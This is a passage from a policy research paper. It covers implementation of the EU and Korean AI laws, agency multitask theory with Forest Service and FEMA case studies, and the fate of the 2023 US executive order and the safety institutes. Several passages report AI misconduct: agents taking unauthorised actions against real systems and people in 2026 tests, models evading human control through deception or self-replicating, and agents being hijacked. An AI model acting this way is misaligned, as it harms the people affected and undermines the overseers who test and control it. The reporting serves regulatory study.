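JTC 21 does not appear to be writing any standard on systemic risk from general-purpose models. The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. The Luxembourg data sheet lists 22 of the committee's main publications and projects, and none of the titles refers to general-purpose models or systemic risk. For now, the code of practice serves in place of a standard.

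This separation has probably helped the catastrophe provisions. The chairs finished the code in about nine months. JTC 21 received its first request in May 2023, and three years later it had published only one of the main standards for high-risk systems. The comparison is a little unfair, because the standards must suit thousands of companies and very different products, while the code's safety chapter applies to a handful of developers. Even so, the slower procedure mostly delayed duties that protect people's rights.

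The committee handles some catastrophic risks, such as failures of AI that controls a power grid or a water supply. One of its projects is guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure. The provisions on these risks were delayed along with the rules on hiring and credit, which suggests that the procedure caused the delay and that the type of harm had little to do with it.

### South Korea's computing threshold

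South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, both supports and regulates the country's AI industry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the Korean approach as development policy combined with a comprehensive AI statute.

Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of the largest systems throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It is the closest thing in the Act to a provision on catastrophic risk, because it applies specifically to the most powerful systems and covers their risks in general. It does not mention weapons or loss of control.

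The enforcement decree sets the threshold at a total of 10^26 computing operations. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious and widespread risk to life, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world met the criteria, although public estimates had already put a few models, such as xAI's Grok 4, above 10^26 operations. The officials must therefore have doubted the estimates or concluded that these models failed another condition.

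The Act's other duties reached companies at once:

- Transparency: companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and must label its output. Realistic deepfakes need a label that people can notice, while an invisible watermark is enough for some other content. No computing threshold applies.
- High-impact AI: companies whose systems affect areas such as health care, hiring and loans must manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight. A system may escape these duties if a person makes the final decision.
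- Local representatives: large foreign companies must appoint someone in Korea to deal with the authorities. The decree sets numerical thresholds for this duty too, such as a million daily users in Korea, but well-known foreign companies exceed them.

The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first could come in January 2027. The maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The grace period covers the whole Act, not just the safety duty. A company can be fined for breaching Article 32 only if the ministry orders it to correct the breach and it disobeys. The same is true of the duties on high-impact AI.

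Industry mainly asked for time and clearer rules, and it won the grace period. In a December 2025 survey by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, 98 per cent of AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, argued that the Act protects the hospitals, banks and public bodies that use AI but not the people affected by their decisions. They also objected that it bans no uses of AI and that the exception for human involvement is a loophole. Their main demands concerned rights, and a lower computing threshold would not have met them.

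The Korean result partly fits the hypothesis that catastrophe provisions do worse, since the safety duty in Article 32 bound nobody while the transparency duty bound many companies. But cost could also explain the difference. The duties on high-impact AI are a better comparison because they are also demanding. The exception for human involvement narrowed them too, but they still applied to some systems, while Article 32 applied to none.

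### The same duty under two thresholds

For most language models, the main training run takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (a piece of text) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose two countries have the same law, which requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of any model trained with more computing than a threshold set by the government. One government sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and the other at 10^26. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations must assess and reduce its risks in the first country but not in the second.

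The table gives rough training costs for three models, assuming that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Operations | Approximate cost of computing | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | $7 million | Exempt | Exempt |
| 5 × 10^25 | $70 million | Covered | Exempt |
| 5 × 10^26 | $700 million | Covered | Covered |

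The European and Korean laws set different thresholds, and a mistake in the number matters more in Korea. The EU's threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Korea's threshold is a minimum, so the ministry cannot apply Article 32 to a smaller model, however dangerous it proves to be.

The choice of threshold can also determine which countries have any developers to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the 10^26 figure from California's law to identify countries with a frontier developer. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are both estimated to have used less computing than that. A European threshold of 10^26 would probably have exempted the EU's best-known developer and applied the duty only to American and perhaps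 Chinese companies.

### The case for a high threshold

Supporters of a high threshold argue that new dangers will appear first in the most powerful models. A model no more capable than dozens already in use adds little risk, and testing it takes up staff that a small regulator could use elsewhere. A low threshold may also burden start-ups and universities. If 10^26 turns out to be too high, the Korean government can lower it by decree, without new legislation.

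The argument about start-ups and universities is weak for training runs this large. A developer that spends about $70 million on computing for one run can probably afford to assess the model's risks. The cost of assessment would matter much more for a run of 10^24 operations, where the same calculation puts the computing cost at about $1.4 million. It might also matter to a company that modifies a large model it didn't train, but the law can treat that case separately.

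The argument about danger is stronger, but it depends on computing being a good measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and better methods then halve the amount needed. The next model with that capability needs only 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26. After three more halvings, the capability would need exactly 10^25 operations, and any further improvement would bring it below a threshold set at that level.

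A fixed threshold can fail to cover models that cheaply reproduce older capabilities, even if, like the EU's, it covers more companies each year. Whether this is a problem depends on how far society has adapted to those capabilities by then. If hospitals and power companies have fixed the weaknesses that last year's model could exploit, a cheap model with the same capabilities is less dangerous.

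Evidence from 2026 also makes it harder to defend a threshold that no existing model meets. Schwab and colleagues report that in July the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. If the models involved meet Korea's criteria, the officials' statement from January is out of date and Article 32 should now apply to any of them that Korean law covers. Otherwise, the criteria exclude some of the systems whose behaviour most needs assessing. To determine which is the case, the ministry would need to know how much computing each model used, which developers often keep secret.

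A regulator could reduce the problem by combining a low threshold with light duties for most models above it. For example, developers could report the computing used for every model above 10^25, along with the results of a few standard tests, and only models with worrying results would need a full assessment. This would cost less than applying every duty at 10^25, and it would let the ministry see whether a threshold of 10^26 was leaving out dangerous models.

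### Grades on the five-step scale

These grades compare each provision with the enacted text as of October 2026 (2 is operative, 3 conditional or optional, and 4 not applied).

| Provision | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU: quality management for high-risk systems | 4 | JTC 21 has published a standard, but legislators have postponed the duty |
| EU: risk management, data and human oversight for high-risk systems | 4 | The standards are late, and legislators have postponed the duties |
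| EU: assessment of systemic risk | 2 | Providers can use the code, and the AI Office can impose fines |
| Korea: safety duty for the largest systems | 4 | Officials said in January that no model met the criteria |
| Korea: transparency | 2, except for fines | The duty applies, but fines cannot begin before 2027 |
| Korea: high-impact AI | 3, without fines for now | Human involvement can exempt a system |
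| Korea: local representatives | 2, except for fines | Large foreign companies exceed the thresholds |

The grade for Korea's safety duty is the most debatable. The Korean legislature presumably expected Article 32 to bind someone, and a duty that binds nobody has no more practical effect than a postponed one. The grade would rise to 2 once the ministry accepted that a model met the criteria and could fine a developer for disobeying an order. One could instead give the duty a 3 now, on the grounds that the Act always made it depend on a number and the decree only supplied that number.

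## How agencies with several goals divide their effort

The EU's AI Office has to deal with copyright, transparency, cybersecurity and catastrophic risk, and its enforcement team is small. When its officials work on copyright policies, they have less time for tests for loss of control. An agency can therefore change what a law achieves through how it allocates staff, even if its rules and guidance stay the same.

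Agencies tend to favour goals that are visible, easy to measure and backed by an organised group. Drawing on economics and political science, Biber (2009) argued in *Too Many Things to Do* that an agency will underperform on a goal if outsiders find progress on it hard to measure and if pursuing it interferes with the agency's main work. This can happen even when nobody has captured the agency and its staff want exactly what the legislature wants. The legislature can't be sure what the staff want, so it rewards the results it can see, which gives the staff a reason to produce more of those results and fewer of the others.

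Almost every US agency has conflicting goals. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must keep unsafe drugs off the market and also approve good ones quickly. Biber cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who found that the FBI long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and gave less attention to drug distribution and other organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug cases carried a greater risk of corruption and scandal.

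### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the economics behind this argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked how an employer should reward someone with several tasks when some of the results are hard to measure. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

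In the simplest version the tasks are independent, meaning that work on one does not make the other any harder. For a single task, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. An official puts effort *t* into the task. The effort is worth *t* to the public and costs her *ct*²/2 in fatigue and lost time.
2. The legislature sees her effort only through a noisy measure, whose errors have variance σ². It gives her a reward of α for each unit it sees.
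3. She works until one more unit of effort would cost her as much as it earns, which gives *t* = α/*c*.
4. The noise makes her reward uncertain. She dislikes uncertainty to a degree *r*, so the noise costs her *r*α²σ²/2.
5. The best reward maximises the value of the work minus both costs, and it comes to α = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

For an agency, the reward might be a larger budget, a friendlier hearing or a promotion for its head.

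Suppose that *rc* = 1 and that an agency has two equally valuable tasks: getting chatbots to identify themselves as machines, which it can measure fairly well (σ² = 0.25), and reducing the risk of losing control of an advanced model, which it can hardly measure (σ² = 9). The best incentive is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the first task and 1/10 = 0.1 for the second. If the tasks are equally demanding, the agency will work eight times as hard on the chatbots. The legislature would not do better with a stronger incentive on the second task, because it would mostly reward or punish the agency for luck.

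An agency's tasks are seldom independent, because its staff have limited time. When two tasks compete for that time, rewarding the measurable one also draws effort away from the other. Let *k* be the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of the next unit on the other. If both tasks are equally valuable, *c* is 1 and the legislature cannot measure the second task at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the first task becomes (1 − *k*)/(1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²)). With *r* = 1, σ² = 0.25 and *k* = 0.5, the best reward is 0.42, about half the 0.8 that is best when the tasks are independent.

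The table shows the effect on an official who cares about her work. She gets one unit of satisfaction from each unit of effort, so she does some of both tasks even without a reward.

| Reward for the measurable task | Effort on the measurable task | Effort on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 |

At a reward of 0.8, she does more work in total but puts only a fifth as much effort into the task nobody can measure as she did with no reward.

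If each hour spent on one task takes an hour from the other, *k* is 1 and the best reward is zero. Suppose an inspector is content to work 40 hours a week and has no preference between checking chatbot labels and studying safety tests. On a fixed salary, she will follow her manager's instruction to spend 20 hours on each. If the agency adds even a small bonus for each label she checks, she gains by spending all her time on labels. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential, even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

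Most civil servants receive a fixed wage, but Congress can punish their agency by cutting its budget, narrowing its powers or calling its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber points out that these sanctions are less precise than a bonus and take up politicians' time. This should weaken the effect in government, but it also gives politicians a reason to check whatever takes little time to check.

Work on one task can make another easier. With *k* = −0.5, the best reward rises to 1.26, because rewarding the measurable task increases effort on both. For example, a regulator that builds a good reporting system for biased hiring tools might also learn about dangerous failures through it.

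Most of the evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from companies. In the electronic components industry, firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents on commission, where individual sales were harder to measure. The model fits that pattern, but it has a single employer who chooses the rewards sensibly. An agency answers to a legislature, a chief executive and the courts, which often want different things.

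### Rare disasters

Success is especially hard to measure when the goal is to prevent something that almost never happens. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year if an agency neglects the risk. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. An agency head who serves for four years has a 96 per cent chance of leaving before one happens. The chance of at least one disaster reaches 50 per cent only after 69 years.

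Suppose that diligence would halve the yearly risk. A diligent agency then has a 90 per cent chance of 20 quiet years, compared with 82 per cent for a negligent one. If an observer first thinks the agency is equally likely to be diligent or negligent, 20 quiet years should raise her confidence in its diligence from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

The multitask formula gives a similarly discouraging result. If one unit of effort is the amount that halves the risk, one year's record of whether a disaster happened has a noise variance of about 400. With *rc* = 1, the best incentive is then about 0.0025. This figure is rough because the model assumes errors that follow a bell curve, whereas a disaster either happens or does not.

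A rare disaster may cause as much expected harm as an everyday hazard. A disaster that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year causes the same expected number of deaths as a hazard that kills 100 people every year. If an agency halves the everyday hazard, its annual statistics will show about 50 fewer deaths, but if it halves the risk of the disaster, they will probably show no change for decades.

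An agency can, however, judge its work by near misses, exercises and equipment tests as well as by disasters. US pilots and controllers have reported near misses to a system run by NASA since 1976. No crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, yet the Federal Aviation Administration continued to treat safety as a central task. But it left much of the certification of the 737 Max to Boeing, the plane's manufacturer, and two 737 Max crashes abroad killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

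AI developers and regulators can also collect reports of near misses, such as the unauthorised actions that AI agents took during tests in 2026. These reports help most with risks that have milder versions. A regulator can learn something about large cyberattacks from small ones, but nobody knows how well a minor act of disobedience in a test predicts a serious loss of control.

### Organised backers

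An organised group can give an agency a reason to pursue a goal that official statistics measure badly. Suppose a logging decision is worth $5 million to one timber company and costs 10 million other people $1 each. The public loses twice as much as the company gains. But officials hear far more often from the company, because it knows how much timber it expected and will complain if it gets less, while few people will write to an agency over a dollar.

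When an agency neglects one of its goals, another agency can sometimes press for it. *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) proposed a model of this, which Biber summarises. For example, a wildlife agency might comment on a forestry agency's plans. Its comments would have little or no legal force, but they could persuade officials, attract political attention or push the forestry agency to measure what it had ignored. A separate office with binding powers would be a stronger remedy, but it would have its own drawbacks.

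Professional staff can have a similar influence from inside the agency. Biber explains that agencies often pay less than private employers and attract people by offering a clear mission. This can help a hard-to-measure goal when that goal is the mission.

### Timber and wildlife in the national forests

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. The 1897 law on running the national forests emphasised timber and water. In 1960 the Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act listed outdoor recreation, grazing, timber, water, and wildlife and fish as purposes of the forests, without ranking them. Shortly afterwards, the head of the Service assured timber executives that the highest sustained yield of timber remained a primary goal.

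The amount of timber cut in the national forests was already rising fast. It grew from about 9 billion board feet in 1960 to almost 13 billion in 1987. (A board foot is a plank one foot square and one inch thick.) This alone does not show that the Service neglected its other goals, because demand for housing grew too. The evidence about monitoring is stronger. In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Service gave wildlife protection very little money and regularly failed to carry out the monitoring in its own plans. A second congressional office reached a similar conclusion in 1992. Some of the Service's planning software required a minimum amount of timber, regardless of the effect on other resources.

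Timber is easy to count, and the Service used timber quotas to judge its employees. Wildlife was much harder to count, and one researcher estimated in the 1980s that tracking yearly changes in one major bird species in a single forest could cost more than $1 million a year. The staff's training also mattered, because more than 90 per cent of the Service's professionals in the 1950s were foresters, and new recruits who did not fit in tended to leave during their probation.

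Some of the ignorance may have been deliberate. In a history of the dispute over the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest, Steven Yaffee argued that officials did not want to learn more about how logging affected the bird because the knowledge could only make their plans harder to defend. If he was right, a goal can stay hard to measure because the agency does not want to measure it.

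There are other explanations for the Service's record. Congressional budget committees and President Reagan pressed it to produce more timber, so it may partly have been obeying politicians. Paul Culhane concluded in a 1981 study that the Service balanced the demands of industry and environmentalists effectively, though he used a much smaller sample of rangers than later surveys did. The meaning of "wildlife" has also changed since 1960, when foresters mostly understood it as game, such as deer, which can benefit from logging. The defence based on this older meaning is weaker after 1976, when a new law required the Service to provide for a diversity of plants and animals.

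The priority for timber did not last. In 1990 the government listed the spotted owl as threatened. In 1991, in a lawsuit brought by environmental groups, a federal judge stopped timber sales in much of the owl's habitat because the Service had not met its duties under the 1976 law. By 1995 the national forests produced only about 4 billion board feet a year. On the five-step scale, wildlife protection was close to step four (kept on paper without being applied) for much of the 1970s and 1980s and reached step two in the 1990s. An organised constituency with access to a court secured protection that the wording of the 1960 act had not.

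The case fits the theory well, but it cannot show which part of the theory explains the outcome, because timber was easier to measure than wildlife, had a richer constituency and matched the staff's training.

### Terrorism and natural disasters at FEMA

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is a better test, because both of its competing goals concerned catastrophe. FEMA began in 1979 as an independent agency coordinating federal disaster assistance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Agency Funding for Homeland Security and Other Activities*, it also paid for disaster relief, local planning, dam safety and projects to reduce damage from future disasters. In 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

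Before the merger, GAO's *Hazard Mitigation* (2002) raised the concern that a greater emphasis on terrorism would leave less attention for natural hazards. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), the two largest grant programmes for terrorism preparedness, one for states and one for big cities, grew from a total of about $130 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion in 2005. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks.

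Many local emergency services objected to these priorities. Of the 39 fire, police and other departments that answered GAO's question, 31 disagreed that federal training, exercises and grants were focused on all kinds of hazard. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. One official worried about equipment "rotting on the shelf". GAO released its report on 11 August 2005, 18 days before Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast.

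The Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* reported that the secretary of homeland security took charge of the response to Katrina, giving the response the cabinet-level status that such emergencies had before FEMA was downgraded. It also reported that a programme to strengthen the New Orleans levees had almost stopped in 2004 for lack of money. But the Army Corps of Engineers was responsible for the levees, so FEMA's merger into the Department of Homeland Security does not explain their condition.

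Hurricane Katrina seems to have changed the balance between the grants surprisingly little. The table compares 2005 with 2019, using figures from GAO's 2005 report and Fortune's *FEMA spends more preparing for terrorism than hurricanes* (2020), which draws on later GAO work.

| Fiscal year | Terrorism programmes | Other preparedness programmes | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, before Katrina | $2.4 billion | $960 million | 71% |
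| 2019 | More than $1 billion | $315 million | About 75% |

However, the two rows appear to count different programmes. The $960 million for 2005 includes $715 million for fire departments, while the 2019 figure seems to leave such grants out. A fairer comparison is between the general emergency management grant and the two main terrorism grants. On that basis, the share for natural and other hazards rose from about 8 per cent in 2005 to about 24 per cent in 2019.

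Most of the improvement came from cuts to the terrorism grants. GAO figures show that yearly allocations to the two main programmes fell from $2.7 billion in 2003 to $1.9 billion in 2005, $1.2 billion in 2006 and just under $1 billion in 2017. Hurricane Katrina cannot have started the decline, which began two years earlier.

Congress responded to Katrina with a 2006 law that returned most preparedness work to FEMA and gave the agency more protection within the department. In 2020, according to Fortune, new programmes were due to provide $660 million for reducing the damage from future disasters. Counterterrorism displaced preparation for natural disasters, which has benefits that are hard to see, but it left relief for victims largely unaffected. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) put federal disaster assistance since 2005 at $460 billion or more.

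### Why terrorism won

Work on terrorism displaced work on hurricanes at FEMA, even though major hurricanes hit the United States more often than terrorists carry out attacks on the scale of 2001. Low probability therefore cannot explain the result. Ease of measurement does not explain it either, because GAO found in 2005 that the lack of comparable standards for the performance of emergency services made it difficult to tell what any of the grants had achieved.

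Visibility and political support are better explanations. People remembered the attacks of 2001, and the department was created because of them. Congress also wrote the priority into law. The three largest grant programmes required recipients to spend the money on preventing or preparing for terrorism, so the department was mostly following instructions. FEMA's case is therefore closer to policy drift than to bureaucratic drift, because the agency's older duties on natural disasters remained while new laws and a new department drew attention away from them.

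The two goals also competed less than one might infer from the grant figures, because many of the tasks were complements, in the multitask model's terms. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted from emergency services, such as search and rescue, were useful for both kinds of disaster. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, told Bloomberg that local officials could use the grants flexibly. A Florida official made the same point about Hurricane Michael in 2018, when many rescuers relied on equipment and training that security grants had paid for.

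They were not complements everywhere. From 2013 to 2018, states and cities put $7.3 billion of $8.3 billion in preparedness grants into preventing attacks, responding to emergencies, and capabilities that serve every purpose. Throughout that period, they rated their own disaster housing and cybersecurity among their weakest capabilities. FEMA had encouraged them to close these gaps and did not forbid them to use the grants for this, so the states and cities share the responsibility. The two neglected tasks also address different risks. Disaster housing mainly helps after storms and fires, while cybersecurity protects against attacks, and a large one could be a man-made catastrophe.

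### Predictions for AI laws

The theory predicts that an agency will neglect duties that are hard to measure and have no organised backers. Some catastrophe provisions do not fit that description, so the theory does not imply that all of them will be neglected. The table gives a rough assessment of five duties that an AI regulator might have.

| Duty | Ease of measurement | Likely backers | Predicted effort |
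|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling of chatbots | High | Consumer groups | High |
| Cyberattacks | Medium, with frequent smaller incidents | Security agencies, banks and other targets | High |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Low for disasters, medium for model tests | Security agencies | Medium to high |
| Discrimination | Medium, if the regulator can get data on decisions | Equality bodies and rights organisations | Medium |
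| Loss of control | Low | A small group of researchers and campaigners | Low |

If the predictions are right, comparing the average catastrophe provision with the average rights provision could hide most of what happened, because provisions on cybersecurity might do better than those on discrimination, and provisions on loss of control worse than both. The prediction about loss of control would be wrong if a regulator with limited staff spent as much effort on loss of control as on cyberattacks for several years without a serious incident prompting that effort.

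Judging by the FEMA case, a regulator would probably move staff to cybersecurity after a large AI-assisted cyberattack, and some of them might come from its work on loss of control. Total effort on catastrophic risk could then rise while work on loss of control shrank. In a specialist body such as an AI safety institute, catastrophic risk would not compete with copyright and consumer protection for staff, but the staff would still have to divide their time among several possible catastrophes.

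## The 2023 US executive order and the US and UK safety institutes

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies tasks in almost every area of AI policy. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to help carry out the order, continued under a new name. The UK founded a similar institute at about the same time and renamed it in February 2025.

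### The order's tasks

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Biden did not need a majority in Congress for it, but the order still offered something to each constituency:

- Catastrophe: agencies had to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests.
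- Security: they had to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure, and propose rules to identify foreign customers of US cloud companies.
- Rights: they had to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits, and report on AI in criminal justice.
- Labour: they had to study job losses, write principles for employers and make clear that workers monitored by AI must still receive pay for all their hours.
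- Innovation: they had to ease visas for AI experts and give researchers access to computing power.

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 150 tasks in the order and more than 50 agencies and other federal bodies responsible for them. In the safety section, which contains most of the security and catastrophe tasks, 90 per cent of tasks had a fixed deadline, compared with 64 per cent for civil rights and 50 per cent for workers. Stanford HAI's earlier research on AI orders had found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out tasks with deadlines. The text of the order therefore gave the catastrophe tasks an advantage before the agencies began implementing it.

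### What agencies completed

The White House claimed in April 2024 that agencies had completed all 69 tasks due within 180 days. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed 49 of them, found 11 in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the remaining nine. It counted a task as implemented only if there was public evidence other than White House fact sheets.

The table sorts tasks due by 27 April 2024 by section of the order, using the line-by-line tracker from Stanford HAI.

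| Section | Tasks due | Implemented | In progress | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 12 | 7 (58%) | 5 | 0 |
| Innovation | 22 | 14 (64%) | 3 | 5 |
| Workers | 3 | 2 (67%) | 0 | 1 |
| Civil rights | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0 | 1 |

Civil rights tasks had the highest completion rate and safety tasks the lowest. But only five civil rights tasks were due, so one more failure would have cut their rate to 60 per cent. Agencies had also made visible progress on every safety task.

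The tasks differed in difficulty too. The four completed civil rights tasks produced a meeting, a plan and two sets of guidance. Two of the five unfinished safety tasks required companies to keep sending reports, so no agency could complete them by a given date. Two others concerned infrastructure and flaws in government software, and Stanford HAI noted that secrecy probably limited what agencies could publish about them.

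A completed task could also have little effect. The tracker marks the task on foreign cloud customers as implemented because the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024, which was all the order required. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump took office, so cloud companies never had to obey it.

The tracker's statuses stop in June 2024, seven months before the revocation, but agencies kept working after June. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that housed the safety institute, published its guidelines on generative AI in July. The Labor Department published fuller principles for employers in October. The Justice Department released its report on AI in criminal justice in December, about five weeks late. This record contains no sign that agencies neglected the tasks on catastrophic risk in favour of the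 others while Biden was in office.

### The rule on reporting by developers

The order's most important duty for AI companies concerned reporting. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies that it believed were developing or planning powerful models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), which would have worked as follows:

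1. Every quarter, a company tells the department about any training run of more than 10^26 operations, or any very large computing cluster, that it has under way or plans within six months.
2. The department sends questions, and the company answers within 30 days. The questions cover its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and the results of its safety tests.
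3. The company has 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up question.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this each quarter and can stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It expected the survey to take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

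The proposal raised the order's interim minimum for the speed of connections within a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude slower clusters. But it dropped the condition that the machines must be in a single data centre, so a company could not escape the rule by spreading them over several sites. The proposal left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, and the department promised to cover those models in a separate survey.

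The legal basis affected how the department justified the rule. It argued that weapons manufacturers and other military suppliers would need powerful models, so the government had to know who was building them and how reliable they were. The reports could also help officials decide whether to encourage the development of more models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was responsible for the rule, also promoted it as a safeguard against misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state actors.

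The proposal also covered loss of control. The department wanted the results of tests for self-replication, and its definition of a powerful model included models that could evade human control through deception. Officials could therefore use security law to ask about a risk that involves no hostile person.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the department did not issue a final rule before Trump took office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed. The department does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. A future president could revive the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

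Finishing the rule sooner might not have saved it. Congress can overturn recent rules by a simple majority in each chamber, and in early 2025 it could still have overturned one issued in late 2024.

### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, which makes this a case of repeal rather than drift. Three days later he ordered a review of all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order (text reproduced by Counsel Stack).

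The repeal affected the order's tasks on both catastrophic risk and rights. Developers of powerful models no longer had a federal duty to report. The guidance on hiring by federal contractors lost its main basis a day after the repeal, when Trump revoked the 1965 order under which the Labor Department had policed discrimination by contractors.

Some work survived because agencies had already finished it or had other reasons to continue. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their study of AI and biological risk in March 2025, under a contract the order had required. In May, Trump gave his science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, but the office missed the deadline.

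Some protections for individual rights also survived. As GAO notes, the White House budget office issued two new memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. These replaced Biden's rules but still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as software that decides who gets benefits, and to assess their effects on the public. Agencies can waive the requirements in some cases.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to the centre

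The US AI Safety Institute's original mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, but in practice it paid more attention to some of these than to others. It and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of 2024. The published results covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and included no tests for discrimination. The US institute's work on labelling synthetic images and preventing non-consensual sexual images of real people came closer to protecting individual rights.

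NIST changed its instructions to outside partners before the institute's name changed. In March 2025 it sent a new research agreement to members of the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. The agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills NIST wanted from them. Members had previously worked on discrimination by race, gender and other characteristics, but NIST now told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

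In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' models, and to protect US companies from burdensome regulation abroad. His announcement did not mention loss of control or discrimination.

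The centre's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that September, followed these instructions closely. It measured how easily attackers could hijack AI agents built on DeepSeek's models and how often the models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. The centre therefore still worked on bias, but its focus was now political bias and no longer included discrimination.

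This was coalitional drift, and Lutnick could bring it about with just a press release because Congress had not created the institute. But a 2020 law directs NIST as a whole to support standards for testing AI for bias. Trump's officials left that law in place but took the subject of bias away from the part of NIST with the most expertise in testing advanced models.

The centre's problems in 2026 affected all its work. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives, according to an Associated Press article published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Congress set aside the same amount in 2024, so the change of mission did not reduce the budget. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run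 the centre as well. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

The White House has also taken more direct control of the centre. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since the White House could give the centre more money and still decide what it may publish.

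The House Science Committee has advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The centre continued its work on weapons risks despite the turmoil. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with the centre about chemistry that could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. The company tested about 30 advanced models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate. The best reached about 67 per cent. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

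("CAISSI" is the centre's latest acronym. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after a presidential order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.)

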